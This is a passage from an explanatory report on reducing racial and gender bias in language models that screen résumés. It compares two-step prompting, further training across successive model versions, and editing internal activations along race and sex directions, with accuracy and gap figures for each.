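| Two steps | 90% | 14% | 52% |
| Two steps, with the right first answer supplied | 92% | 80% | 86% |

The instruction made the model treat groups alike almost every time. The two-step method led it to treat them differently in nearly all cases, and in the first step it marked group membership as relevant in 97% of the questions, when the correct share was half. Zhang, Wang and colleagues emphasise the rise in difference awareness, but the model became less accurate overall on these questions.

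The method worked better in other cases, raising GLM-5.1's overall accuracy on the same questions from 55% to 71% and GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy on questions about harmful assumptions from 57% to 69%. The last row of the table suggests that the hardest part is recognising when a difference matters. A developer who knows what a system is for could sometimes specify this in advance, for instance by telling a recruiting tool which legal exceptions apply.

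### Correcting a model with further training

Developers also train finished models to behave better, but the effect of this training on bias is hard to isolate. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that it caused the preference for women and non-White candidates. Results from successive OpenAI models fit that idea. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then improved their methods.

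These models also differ in size and original training data, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that later stages of training changed bias only slightly, though it did not measure hiring decisions. A better test would give two copies of a model the same further training, except that only one copy would receive the examples meant to reduce bias. It would then compare their responses to realistic paired résumés and to questions about real group differences.

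### Editing a model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal activity. As a model reads a text, each layer represents every word as a long list of numbers, like the coordinates of a point in space. The researchers gave the model invented cases about Black and White people and calculated the average point for each group. The direction from one average to the other is roughly how the model represents race. They did the same for sex.

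While the model reads a real résumé, software moves each point along the race direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original point, u is the race direction scaled to length 1, v·u is v's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If White candidates average 3 along the race direction and Black candidates average −1, the midpoint is 1. The software moves every point to 1 along that direction and leaves the rest of its position unchanged. It makes a similar correction for sex.

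This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting tested, and usually below 1. It also worked when a college rather than a name revealed race, even though the researchers had calculated the direction from other cases. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

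Only someone with access to a model's internal activity can make this edit, so an employer that rents a closed model has to ask the vendor to do it. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, and did not look at combinations of race and gender. The edit also removes information about race even when it is relevant. That suits a tool that only screens résumés, but a general assistant that always used the edit might get worse at questions like the one about the hijab. The researchers did not test this.
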